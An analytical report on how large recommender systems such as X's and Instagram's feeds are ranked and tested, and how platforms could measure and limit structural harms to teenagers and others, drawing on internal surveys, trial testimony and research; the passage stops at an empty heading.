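# Monitoring and Limiting the Societal Effects of Large Recommender Systems

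## How recommender systems are steered, and what a limit on their societal effects would be

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items each user sees, such as the videos in a feed or the stories in a news app. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. The first ones appeared in the mid-1990s, when GroupLens asked readers of Usenet, an early internet forum, to rate posts with a single keystroke. It then used the ratings of similar readers to predict what each person would like. Most people do not rate what they read, so designers turned to behaviour that users produce anyway, such as the clicks that Google News relied on by the mid-2000s. Current systems combine clicks, comments, watch time and other behaviour into a single measure, engagement, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff.

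Recommender systems now choose much of what billions of people see, and people have long argued about the effects. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) found mixed evidence of effects on adolescent well-being, political polarisation and news consumption. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) claimed that the companies running these systems set themselves no limit on such effects. Nathaniel Lubin had directed digital strategy in Barack Obama's White House, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert was a product lead at Mozilla and a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech. Understanding their claim requires knowing how operators steer a feed.

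### From a pool of posts to a feed

X (formerly Twitter) offers the most detailed public example. Its 2023 code release was the first in which a major platform disclosed its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* X's documentation from May 2026 sets out the whole sequence of steps (X, 2026). Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the company added its production weights on 13 August 2026.

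When a user opens the app, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from a search across the whole network. For that search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second model turns each post into another, and the system retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

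Next, a larger model predicts how this particular user would respond to each remaining post. It makes about sixty predictions per post, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. They include the probability of a like, a reply, a copied link or a report to the moderators, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

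score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · Pₐ(u, i)

Here Pₐ(u, i) is the predicted probability (or duration) of response type a by user u to post i, and wₐ is the weight of that response. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Suppose the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that a user will like a post, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a report. Those three terms come to 0.05, 0.05 and about −0.023, so the post scores roughly 0.077. If the chance of a report were 1 in 2,000, the last term would be −0.117 and the total would be negative.

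The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. That claim, which spread after the release, came from dividing 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to matter at all.

The system then adjusts the scores. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score, and posts from strangers keep 75 per cent. The system sorts the candidates, selects 50, runs a last check for spam, violence and the like, and shows 35. Whatever the user does next goes into the history that shapes the next request and into the data engineers use to retrain the model.

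The model learns the predictions from data, but people choose the weights, which give an operator the most direct way to steer the system. The August code shows that X raised the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, which favours conversation among acquaintances. Operators can also add terms to the sum. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and a model can learn to predict the answer, which is then added like any other predicted response, as Partnership on AI describes. A high score still doesn't guarantee that the user is glad to have seen the post. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026) reported a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest.

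### How a change to the feed gets launched

Published weights do not show how a feed affects its users. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about the boost that Twitter gave paying subscribers in 2023. The boost's effect on their reach depended on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and only Twitter could know the size of that effect, if it had tested it.

Teams usually test a change with an A/B test, which gives the changed product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the unchanged one. To try the higher reply weight, a team might switch it on for one per cent of users and leave a matching group alone. Because chance alone decides who gets which feed, any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Large platforms often start a new feature with a small share of users in a few places and widen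 the rollout if the results look good. Teams also keep holdout groups, randomly chosen users who go without a set of changes for months, to measure the changes' combined effect.

Company policy determines which numbers count as good. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, relied on two measures to justify any significant update to the News Feed: the number of people who logged in on at least six days out of seven, and the total number of likes and comments. Lubin and Gilbert cite this as a sign of how much growth dominates.

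*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a more careful rule. It divides the measures into success metrics, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen by more than a set margin. The team launches the change if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the damage exceeds the margin, and the change passes only if the data rule this out. If the margin is a 1 per cent loss, a change passes when the plausible range for its true effect is −0.4 to +0.6 per cent, but fails when the range is −1.5 to +1.0 per cent. In the second case the test has found no damage, but it was too small to rule out a loss greater than the margin. Each added guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail through bad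 luck, so the paper also adjusts the individual tests to keep the rates of wrongful launches and wrongful rejections below chosen limits.

A company could in principle make teenage depression a guardrail metric. To do so, it would have to think about harm differently than it does in content moderation.

### Harm from one post and harm from a feed

Lubin and Gilbert distinguish acute harm from structural harm. Acute harm is damage that a particular item or act does in a short time. An example is a threatening message, which has a sender, a victim and a text that a moderator can read and remove. Structural harm is damage to a defined population that builds up through repeated exposure and cannot be traced to one item. Their main example is harm to the mental health of teenagers who spend months comparing themselves with the people in their feeds.

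Moderation decides which posts are eligible, and ranking then determines which few dozen of the thousands of eligible posts a person sees, in what order and how often. Even perfect moderation, which removed every rule-breaking post before anyone saw it, would eliminate threats but hardly change a teenager's feed, because no rule forbids a photograph of somebody else's holiday or body. The social comparison these photographs prompt builds up through ranking. If feeling worse leads some users to scroll more, their engagement rises and the ranking model learns to supply more of the posts that made them feel worse.

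A stricter rulebook would not close the gap either, because the ranking will tend to favour content that only just complies, however strict the rules are. As Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, companies have acknowledged that borderline content, which comes close to breaking a rule without doing so, often gets more engagement and hence more promotion.

Counting violations can also make a problem look smaller than it is to the people who experience it. Lubin and colleagues compare Facebook's report that 0.08 per cent of content views broke its bullying and harassment rule with surveys in which 11 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had been bullied within a week. Part of the gap arises because much of what teenagers experience as bullying breaks no rule. Another part arises because Facebook's figure counts views rather than people. At 0.08 per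 cent, one view in 1,250 is a violation, and a heavy user can see that many posts in days. A rate per view therefore doesn't show how many people are affected, which is what matters for structural harm.

Structural harm is also harder to establish. The World Happiness Report (2026) similarly distinguishes direct harms to adolescents, such as cyberbullying or contact with sexual predators, from indirect ones, such as a gradual rise in anxiety and depression. According to its chapter on the subject, no researcher is known to dispute that the direct harms reach millions of adolescents a year, and the fiercest scientific debate is about the indirect ones.

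Lubin and Gilbert draw on the history of public health to argue that a platform can measure whether feeds affect mood without first having a theory of how they do. John Snow traced London's cholera outbreak of 1854 to a water pump without knowing what organism caused the disease, and the parish authorities removed the pump's handle because of his findings. The analogy is a good one for acting before the mechanism is known. It is weaker on the outcome to be measured, because nobody disputed the deaths Snow counted, whereas people disagree about how to measure something like low mood and how much of it is too much.

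### Three feedback loops

Lubin and Gilbert describe the steering of a platform as three feedback loops, which they name experience, goals and standards.

The experience loop takes in what users do and how they feel about the product, mostly through engagement metrics. It changes the order of the queue and, through A/B tests, the product itself. Lubin and Gilbert don't say how fast the loop runs, but X's code gives an idea. X keeps a pool of scored posts for three minutes and then builds a new one, so a user's behaviour can alter the feed within minutes, though product changes take longer.

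The standards loop concerns what a company will tolerate. Lubin and Gilbert describe it in little detail, calling it largely implicit, and poorly understood because no direct system of assessment feeds it. It seems to rely on whatever evidence of harm reaches someone with the power to act, such as an internal survey or an experiment on misinformation. This evidence occasionally changes a decision. Lubin and Gilbert cite press reports that companies have scaled back harmful effects after seeing survey results. They give no timetable for the loop, and it probably has none. Several of the employees who pushed for such decisions later left their companies, not always by choice.

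The goals loop would sit between these two. Its inputs would be measures of societal effect on particular populations, possibly including a short depression questionnaire, computed alongside engagement. It would adjust the bounds within which product teams can optimise, and Lubin and Gilbert compare it to a circuit breaker. They propose a schedule only for this loop, with quarterly assessments for products with 50 million monthly users and monthly ones from 100 million, as part of a nine-step regime for setting and enforcing the goals. The combined effect of a quarter's changes would have to avoid making things worse, though no single change would have to pass. If a holdout comparison across the whole product showed harm, the company would go back to the last version that passed.

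They wrote that in June 2023 major platforms had the experience loop and an implicit version of the standards loop, but lacked the goals loop. In *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms*, a summary for general readers, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) added that, as far as they knew, platforms did not regularly or systematically assess how their products affected mental health.

The hedge "so far as we know" is important because Lubin and Gilbert were outsiders who relied on leaks, journalism and conversations with employees, and a company can have a goal without announcing it. Still, a single platform would disprove the claim if it had an explicit goal with a measure, a population, a threshold and a consequence for missing it. A well-being survey that no decision depends on would not count, nor would a one-off choice to drop a harmful feature.

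### The limit in symbols

Lubin and Gilbert describe the goals loop in words. Written as mathematics, it is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise E(π) over all π in Π, subject to H_g(π) ≤ τ_g for every g in G

- π is a ranking policy, the complete rule that turns a user's history and a pool of candidates into an ordered feed. It includes the models, the weights and the filters. Π is the set of all policies the company could run.
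- E(π) is the total engagement that policy π produces.
- g is a population, such as girls aged 13 to 15, and G is the list of populations under protection.
- H_g(π) is the measured harm to population g under policy π, for example the rise in its average depression score compared with similar people on a reference feed.
- τ_g is the threshold, the most harm to g that the limit allows, in the same units as H_g.

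The company may do as it likes within the limit. Lubin and Gilbert consider this a strength because it preserves designers' discretion and because they expect most products to pass easily.

An alternative is to treat harm as one more weighted term and maximise E(π) − Σ_g λ_g H_g(π), where the weight λ_g is the amount of engagement that offsets one unit of harm to population g. An invented example with a single population, a weight of 6 and a threshold of 2 shows the difference.

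| Feed | Engagement | Harm | Engagement − 6 × harm | Within the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 94 | Yes |
| B | 110 | 3 | 92 | No |
| C | 150 | 7 | 108 | No |

While only A and B exist, both methods choose A. Once the engineers discover C, the weighted sum selects it, even though it is the most harmful of the three feeds, because its engagement outweighs its harm. The limit still selects A. A weight on harm above 8⅓ would have kept C out, but nobody could have known that before C existed. In smooth problems, the weight that reproduces a given limit is the Lagrange multiplier, the engagement lost by tightening the limit by one unit, and it changes whenever the product changes. A weighted sum also lets a gain for one population offset a loss to another, which separate limits for each g prevent.

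The limit also has a fault, because it does not penalize harm below the threshold. The system will choose a feed with a harm of 1.9 over one with a harm of 0.1 if the first earns slightly more engagement. With a weighted term, reducing harm always improves a feed's score.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the values that each post expresses, then raises or lowers posts according to weights that users can set or the system can learn. This works because each label applies to a single post. X's penalty for posts that users are likely to report works for the same reason. Structural harm can't be labeled this way because, by definition, no single post carries it. H_g can be observed only after a whole policy has run on a group of people for some time. A limit on H_g therefore belongs in the decision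 to launch a policy, as a guardrail metric with τ_g as the margin. Platforms already have most of what they need to do this.

Stray and colleagues point out that an optimising system needs a definition of good as well as a list of things to avoid. A news recommender that promotes nothing false, for example, still has to choose among true stories. The constrained problem keeps E(π) as its definition of good, so if engagement is the wrong aim, a limit makes the feed less harmful without making it serve people any better.

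H_g(π) is also hard to observe. An A/B test compares people who have the change with people who do not, and it is accurate only if the change does not affect the second group. Lubin and colleagues note that users strongly influence one another and that many of the effects are slow and occur at the level of whole ecosystems. If half the pupils in a school get a new ranking that makes them more anxious, and their anxiety spreads to the other half, the difference between the groups shrinks and the test understates the harm.

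## What platforms measure about their users' experience

Companies collect a good deal of evidence about how people experience their products, though they cannot identify structural harm directly from their logs. The table lists the main instruments. Most of what outsiders know about the last instrument concerns Instagram, because a whistleblower and several lawsuits revealed its survey.

| Instrument | What it records | Who sees it | What it feeds |
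|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and retention metrics | Clicks, likes, watch time, return visits | Product teams and their managers | Ranking, launch decisions, staff incentives |
| Satisfaction surveys | Opinions of a post or of the whole product | Product and research teams | Ranking, through models that predict the answers; some launch decisions |
| Prevalence | Share of views that go to rule-breaking content | Moderation managers and the public | Moderation |
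| Bad-experience surveys | Share of users who met a given problem in the past week | Researchers and the teams they brief | Tracking of safety work |

### Engagement, and why companies rank by it

Engagement data are cheap and quick to collect. Companies also track retention, or whether users still return after weeks or months. In many companies, staff performance reviews and incentives depend heavily on engagement, according to *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's follow-up to its March 2025 report on feed design.

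Ranking by engagement has reasonable arguments in its favor. For *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, who with several colleagues had written up a day-long workshop with people from eight platforms. The group agreed that ranking by engagement improves long-term retention. Stray thinks it often serves users too, since somebody who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the product. The obvious alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts in the order they appeared. Research cited by the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that such feeds can expose people to more harmful content and encourage spammy posting, and that some users switch back to the ranked feed.

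Retention is still weak evidence of benefit. A teenager may open an app every day because her friends are there, or out of a habit she would like to break. The workshop also concluded that low-quality posts, such as clickbait, often get high engagement. In 2019 Facebook ran an experiment, the Minimum Integrity Holdout, that removed the quality signals from the ranking of some people's feeds, including predictions that a post was clickbait or came from an authoritative source. Those people used Facebook less. According to Iyer, such signals looked bad on the company's metrics for two years before their benefit showed.

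Facebook's result therefore favours ranking by engagement and correcting it with another measure. According to Stray, no large platform has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015, though Iyer added that engagement terms still dominate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most companies run no holdout longer than a quarter, so few could notice an effect that takes two years to appear. In the institute's example, a team that cuts annoying notifications may see daily minutes fall and reverse the change long before retention has had time to improve.

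### Satisfaction surveys

Users may regret what they click on, so companies also survey them about what they saw. YouTube has asked viewers whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post was good for the world. Most users never answer these questions about most of the posts they see, so the companies train a model on the answers they have to predict how each user would answer about each candidate post. Stray compares this to predicting a click. The technology is the same, but the company can word the question to learn something it can't learn from clicks.

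A signal that is easier to collect comes from the small cross that Facebook and Instagram put on each post. Tapping the cross removes the post and counts against it. Most feed controls are used by only 1 or 2 per cent of users, but people use this one considerably more, and Hendrix's guests said that it correlates strongly with what users would say if asked.

Platforms cannot train a ranking model in this way on questions about the whole product, such as how likely the user is to recommend it to a friend, because the answers aren't about any particular post. The answers can still show whether people with a new feed are happier than people with the old one, which is closer to what a limit on structural harm requires. But willingness to recommend an app is a poor measure of mental health.

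Recent accounts suggest that companies make limited use of what they measure about users' experience. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has been talking to designers and product managers since its 2025 report, calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Surveys are hard to word, the answers are noisy, and frequent surveys annoy people. Companies often use surveys to gauge general sentiment without changing the ranking.

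Pinterest asks its users about "inspiration" and "personal relevance", and uses the answers to check new models before launch and to diagnose problems. The dating app Hinge asks users how their in-person dates went. Users' experience is unusually easy for Hinge to measure because they want a relationship and can say whether they are getting closer to one, whereas a video feed has no comparable outcome to ask about.

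### Prevalence

Meta publishes a Community Standards Enforcement Report every quarter. Its headline measure is prevalence:

prevalence = views of content that breaks a rule ÷ all views of content

In a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, the State of Tennessee quoted Instagram's prevalence figures for the third quarter of 2021. Content that broke the rule on suicide and self-injury received less than 0.05 per cent of views, and content that broke the rule on bullying and harassment received between 0.05 and 0.06 per cent. These figures are estimated shares of views, although Tennessee describes prevalence as the share of posted content that Meta removes. The state alleges that Meta directed employees to promote prevalence as "the most important measure of a healthy online community".

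Prevalence is a sensible way to judge moderators because it depends on how often people see violating posts, so a post removed before anyone sees it adds nothing to the figure. Prevalence also has consequences inside the company. Arturo Bejar ran Facebook's safety and user-care teams until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He told a Senate subcommittee that metrics at Meta determine priorities and even how many people work in a department (Bejar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*).

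Bejar and a colleague said that managers who had built careers on improving prevalence resisted the idea that the approach was failing, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a *Wall Street Journal* article. Meta's spokesman disputed this, saying that the company acts on both prevalence and user surveys and was continuing to work on both.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

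The survey at the centre of that dispute was based on the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a list of problems that Instagram staff had compiled from every channel through which users complain. Instagram (2024), a set of internal slides that became a court exhibit, describes how the researchers turned the list into a survey. Meta's existing tracking survey, TRIPS, focused on experiences that break its policies. The new survey reused some of the TRIPS questions and all of its answer options, and added problems that the policies don't cover.

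The survey's 22 questions covered experiences such as unwanted sexual advances, bullying, self-harm, and feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, as well as app crashes and too many ads. Users could answer each question "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". The rates below count only the first answer.

Instagram collected the data from a random sample of users between 27 June and 8 July 2021. Each person answered five of the 22 questions, chosen at random. Anyone who had experienced at least one of the five problems was then asked more about one of them, such as where in the app it happened, how often, and what they did about it. The Record printed the sample size as "238,00", apparently a misprint for 238,000. If so, an average of about 54,000 people answered each question.

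The researchers also surveyed a holdout group, users who had not received the changes that Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. They chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. The only significant differences they listed were that people who received the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images or trouble with posting, and more likely to report worries about data privacy.

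Instagram had measured bad experiences under two versions of the product, broken down by age and sex. These measurements provide most of what is needed to estimate H_g(π), the harm to a population under a ranking policy. The company used them to evaluate its safety work, and could have used the same comparison to test a change to the ranking.

#### Results by age

Overall, 51.6 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about in the past week. The rate was 54.1 per cent at ages 13 to 15, 57.3 per cent at 16 and 17, and 31.2 per cent at 45 and over. These figures are hard to interpret because they leave out any problems covered by the 17 questions each person was not shown, and they include people whose only complaint was too many ads.

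Bejar told the senators that 51 per cent of users had a negative experience each week, which is apparently the same result. He said that only 1 per cent of those users reported the content, and that 2 per cent of the reports led to its removal. At those rates, out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 would have a bad experience in a week, 51 would report it and one would get the content taken down. Some of the gap is harmless, because negative experiences include problems such as crashes, which users would not report as rule-breaking posts. The number of reports also depends on the form's design. During Bejar's earlier time at Facebook, 11 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the first version of a form for getting help, and 82 per cent completed a later version that covered more problems.

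The individual questions are more useful. Here they are beside the published prevalence of the nearest rule violation.

| Experience on Instagram | Share of views breaking the related rule | All users, past week | Ages 13–15, past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw self-harm or a threat of it | under 0.05% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| Saw someone bullied | 0.05–0.06% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Was bullied | 0.05–0.06% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
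| Received unwanted sexual advances | 0.05–0.06% | 11.9% | 13.0% |

The youngest users had the highest rates on eight of the 22 questions, more than any other age group. The averages for teenagers don't show the large differences between girls and boys. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4 per cent of girls had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6 per cent of boys. Boys were more likely to have been bullied (14.4 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent of girls).

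The follow-up questions help separate the recommender's effects from those of the rest of the app. Of the people who had received unwanted advances, 68.6 per cent said it happened in private messages, which a better-ranked feed would hardly affect. Better ranking could do more about social comparison, where the post came from someone the user did not know in 64.9 per cent of cases and from someone they knew offline in only 15.5 per cent. After a bad experience, people most often blocked or muted the account, and the next most common response was to close Instagram, so some harm already reduces engagement, at least for the moment.

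The research team had to correct these numbers. Bejar's email to Meta's leaders in October 2021 gave 24.4 per cent for unwanted advances among 13- to 15-year-olds, 21.8 per cent for being bullied and 39.4 per cent for negative comparison. The team later revised the first figure to 13 per cent. The slides show 10.8 per cent for bullying, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* gives the final figure for comparison as more than a fifth. All three figures fell by roughly half, which suggests a common error in the first calculation. A company that based a launch decision on such a survey would need to check its calculations more carefully than Meta checked these.

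Accurate measurements are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. At a trial in August 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it was news to him that employees had limited his exposure to teen safety data (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). According to *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026), a Meta lawyer had ordered staff to remove some of these data from an internal presentation in 2023. Mosseri denied telling anyone to restrict what he saw.

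### How 0.05 per cent and one in eight can both be true

About one in eight young teenagers (13 per cent) received unwanted advances in a week. A rate that high can coexist with a tiny prevalence of rule-breaking posts. Suppose 800 people each see 1,000 posts in a week, and 0.05 per cent of those 800,000 views are of rule-breaking posts. That makes 400 views of rule-breaking posts, and the number of people affected depends on how those views are distributed among the 800.

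| How the 400 bad views fall | People who see at least one | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 40 each on 10 people | 10 | 1.25% |
| 4 each on 100 people | 100 | 12.5% |
| At random across everyone | about 315 | about 39% |

Prevalence is 0.05 per cent in every row. It can fall even when more people are harmed. If moderators halve the bad views to 200, but each one now reaches a different person, prevalence drops to 0.025 per cent while the share of users affected doubles from one in eight to one in four.

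Posts can hurt someone without breaking a platform's rules. Bejar testified that at Facebook before 2015, well over 90 per cent of the problems people reported did not violate policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked benign to an outsider.

Tennessee treats the gap as evidence that Meta misled the public. Whatever a court decides, the survey figures also have limitations. The question on bullying counted insults, disrespect and being left out, which is broader than most people's idea of bullying. Respondents may also have misremembered something from ten days earlier as happening that week. The survey asked for age last, and only 67.5 per cent of respondents got that far, so the age breakdowns leave out about a third of the sample. If people who had a bad week were more willing to finish, the rates for each age group are too high.

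Neither figure captures harm that builds up over months. A girl who feels slightly worse about herself every week may answer "yes" in both week 1 and week 40, so her answers would not show the decline. Instagram's logs could have partly filled this gap. Its researchers had a table of social-comparison metrics that counted, for each user, the past week's views of posts that a model had scored as high in negative content. In principle, Instagram could have followed that exposure over months and compared it with changes in mood.

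### Surveys from outside the companies

Outside researchers can ask users of every platform the same questions, which no company does in public. The University of Southern California's Neely Center runs an index that does this. In September 2026, its researchers and colleagues at Stanford and New York University published a study of 472 Americans aged 13 to 17, who reported their bad experiences on 20 platforms, including email and text messaging. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian 2026) reports that unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more disturbing images, more unwanted sexual images and more content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves, and TikTok disrupted sleep the most. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan 2026) notes that YouTube users reported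 much less sleep disruption and negative comparison than users of TikTok or Instagram.

The researchers also asked about life offline, which gives the online figures a baseline. More teenagers had been bullied in person than on any single platform, but unwanted sexual images and violent images were more common online. Iyer, who co-wrote the study, has testified as an expert witness in a trial against Meta, so the company has obvious grounds to challenge the findings. The small sample is a more serious limitation. With 472 respondents, a rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way, and a wider one among the users of a single platform, whereas Instagram's own survey could detect a change of one point.

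Some of the same researchers now plan to run a continuous American survey based on Instagram's questions, announced in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026). Jon Haidt believes social media is a leading cause of the teenage mental health crisis and Jeff Hancock considers it one of many contributing factors, but both want figures that parents and regulators can compare across platforms and over time.

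*Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) presents the second wave of a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds by the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. The foundation ran the first wave in summer 2025, just before new online safety duties took effect. Over a third of the respondents reported seeing high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders.

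Surveys of harm tend to leave out the benefits people get from a platform. The Pew Research Center's *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) covers both harms and benefits, and found that American teenagers use the three apps largely for fun and connection.

Outside surveys also lack random assignment. Teenagers choose their platforms, so if TikTok users sleep badly, the app may be keeping them up, or teenagers who were awake anyway may be opening TikTok. Instagram could distinguish between such explanations for its own app by surveying both groups in an A/B test, as it did with its holdout in 2021. An outside panel would need the company's help to do this.

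## Reading a platform's unstated standards from its decisions

A company may never write down how much engagement it would give up to spare users a bad experience, but each product change it accepts or refuses gives some evidence of the amount. An outsider can therefore collect product changes that reduced some harm but also reduced engagement, note which ones the company accepted, and work out what trade-off between harm and engagement would explain its choices. Economists use much the same method to infer what shoppers value from what they buy. Applied to a platform, it estimates the kind of implicit standard that Lubin and Gilbert believed platforms already had.

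### A price from two decisions

In this invented example, a company tests two changes to its feed. It measures harm by the percentage of users who report a bad experience in the past week, and engagement by sessions, the number of times people open the app.

| Change | Cut in bad experiences | Cost in sessions | Cost per point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 points | 0.10% | 0.20% | Refused |
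| B | 0.3 points | 0.01% | about 0.03% | Accepted |

Suppose the company will give up at most λ per cent of sessions to cut bad experiences by one percentage point. It then accepts a change that cuts bad experiences by b points and loses c per cent of sessions whenever λ is greater than c/b. Refusing A implies that λ is at most about 0.20, and accepting B implies that it is at least about 0.03. This λ works like the weight on harm in a weighted sum of engagement and harm, except that nobody at the company has chosen it.

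The top of that range is six times the bottom, but more decisions would narrow it. A change that cut 0.4 points and lost 0.04 per cent of sessions would lose 0.10 per cent per point. That figure would become the new lower bound if the company accepted the change, or the new upper bound if it refused. If the company instead refused a change that lost only 0.02 per cent per point, no single limit on sessions lost per point would fit its decisions. The limit might have changed over time, the company might care more about some users than others, or it might have refused for a reason unrelated to engagement.

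Managers might instead have made the same two decisions by refusing any change that loses more than 0.05 per cent of sessions, however much good it does. A decision on a change with a large benefit and a large loss, such as one that cut 5 points but lost 0.10 per cent of sessions, would help tell this cap apart from the limit on the loss per point described above. That change loses only 0.02 per cent of sessions per point, so a company with the per-point limit would accept it, while a company with the cap would refuse. The distinction matters because no amount of evidence about harm would persuade a company with a cap to accept a larger loss.

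### Facebook's experiment with posts "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the best-known case, a set of experiments whose results Facebook engineers and data scientists posted on the company's internal network in November 2020. When the company surveyed users on whether posts were good or bad for the world, users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had a large audience. The team used a model to predict these answers and demoted posts in the News Feed based on the predictions.

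In early tests users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in its summary that the results were good except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first approach had, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved the weaker version.

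Facebook could choose the weak version instead of the strong one, so rejecting the strong version doesn't show, as it might have for change A, that the company put little weight on harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strong version cut bad experiences by 0.5 points but lost 0.10 per cent of sessions, while the weak one cut bad experiences by 0.4 points and lost no sessions. By choosing the weak version, the company would give up a further cut of 0.1 points to keep 0.10 per cent of sessions. That implies only that it would sacrifice less than 1 per cent of sessions per point, a far looser limit than the 0.20 per cent we would get from considering the strong version alone. Approving the weak version implies nothing about the lower limit, since even a company unwilling to lose any sessions to reduce harm would have no reason to refuse it.

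The article doesn't give the size of either the benefit or the loss, so nobody can calculate the actual bound. It does show that a fall in sessions was enough to make a team rework a change it otherwise liked. The summary doesn't mention an executive's veto, but the team may have changed course because it knew how executives would react. A Facebook spokesman told the newspaper that the company had never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That could be true even if Facebook often used engagement to choose between two versions that were both acceptable on other grounds.

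Other refusals had little to do with engagement. Facebook staff had proposed "correct the record", a feature that would tell users they had interacted with false news and direct them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed it because it would mostly notify people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, disputed this and said the tool had been less effective than hoped. If either account is right, engagement played no part in the decision, and anyone who entered it in a table like the one above would wrongly infer from it how much engagement Facebook was willing to give up.

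The company was more willing to act in an emergency. Days after the November 2020 election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers, and mainstream outlets became more visible while partisan pages became less so. Employees asked whether the calmer feed could stay, even though its effect on time spent was unclear. Rosen said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

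### Hidden like counts

In 2020 Instagram tested another change, Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts. Earlier research had suggested that getting fewer likes was linked to worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, state attorneys general presented evidence that Meta had estimated the change would reduce its advertising revenue by 1 per cent and then declined to make it the default.

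Meta has long said that the study's results were inconclusive. If hiding likes would have cut some measure of harm by 2 points, Meta's refusal to do so implies that it values a one-point reduction at less than 0.5 per cent of revenue. But the refusal implies nothing about that value if hiding likes would not have helped teenagers, and an inconclusive test does not rule out either case.

### Take a Break

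More recent evidence comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to addict children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied this. A settlement ended the trial in its second week, so the court never ruled on the testimony.

One witness at the trial was George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, one of Volichenko's first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used Take a Break. Instagram launched this feature in December 2021 to suggest a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length. At that time users had to switch it on themselves, and Volichenko testified that roughly two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users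 took up features of this kind.

| Figure | What it describes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Teenagers who kept the reminder on, out of those who had set it | Blog post by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, December 2021 |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who used the feature | Internal Meta document |
| About 0.2% | Teenagers who took up the feature | Volichenko's testimony |
| Under 0.165% | Teenagers who switched it on and then took the break | Measurement by Volichenko's team |

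The figures may come from different dates, but they could all be true of the same 1,000 teenagers. Eighteen might turn the reminder on, 17 of them keep it on, and one or two take a break. Parents who read the blog post learned only about the 17 out of 18 who kept it on. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used the feature, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

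#### The refused default

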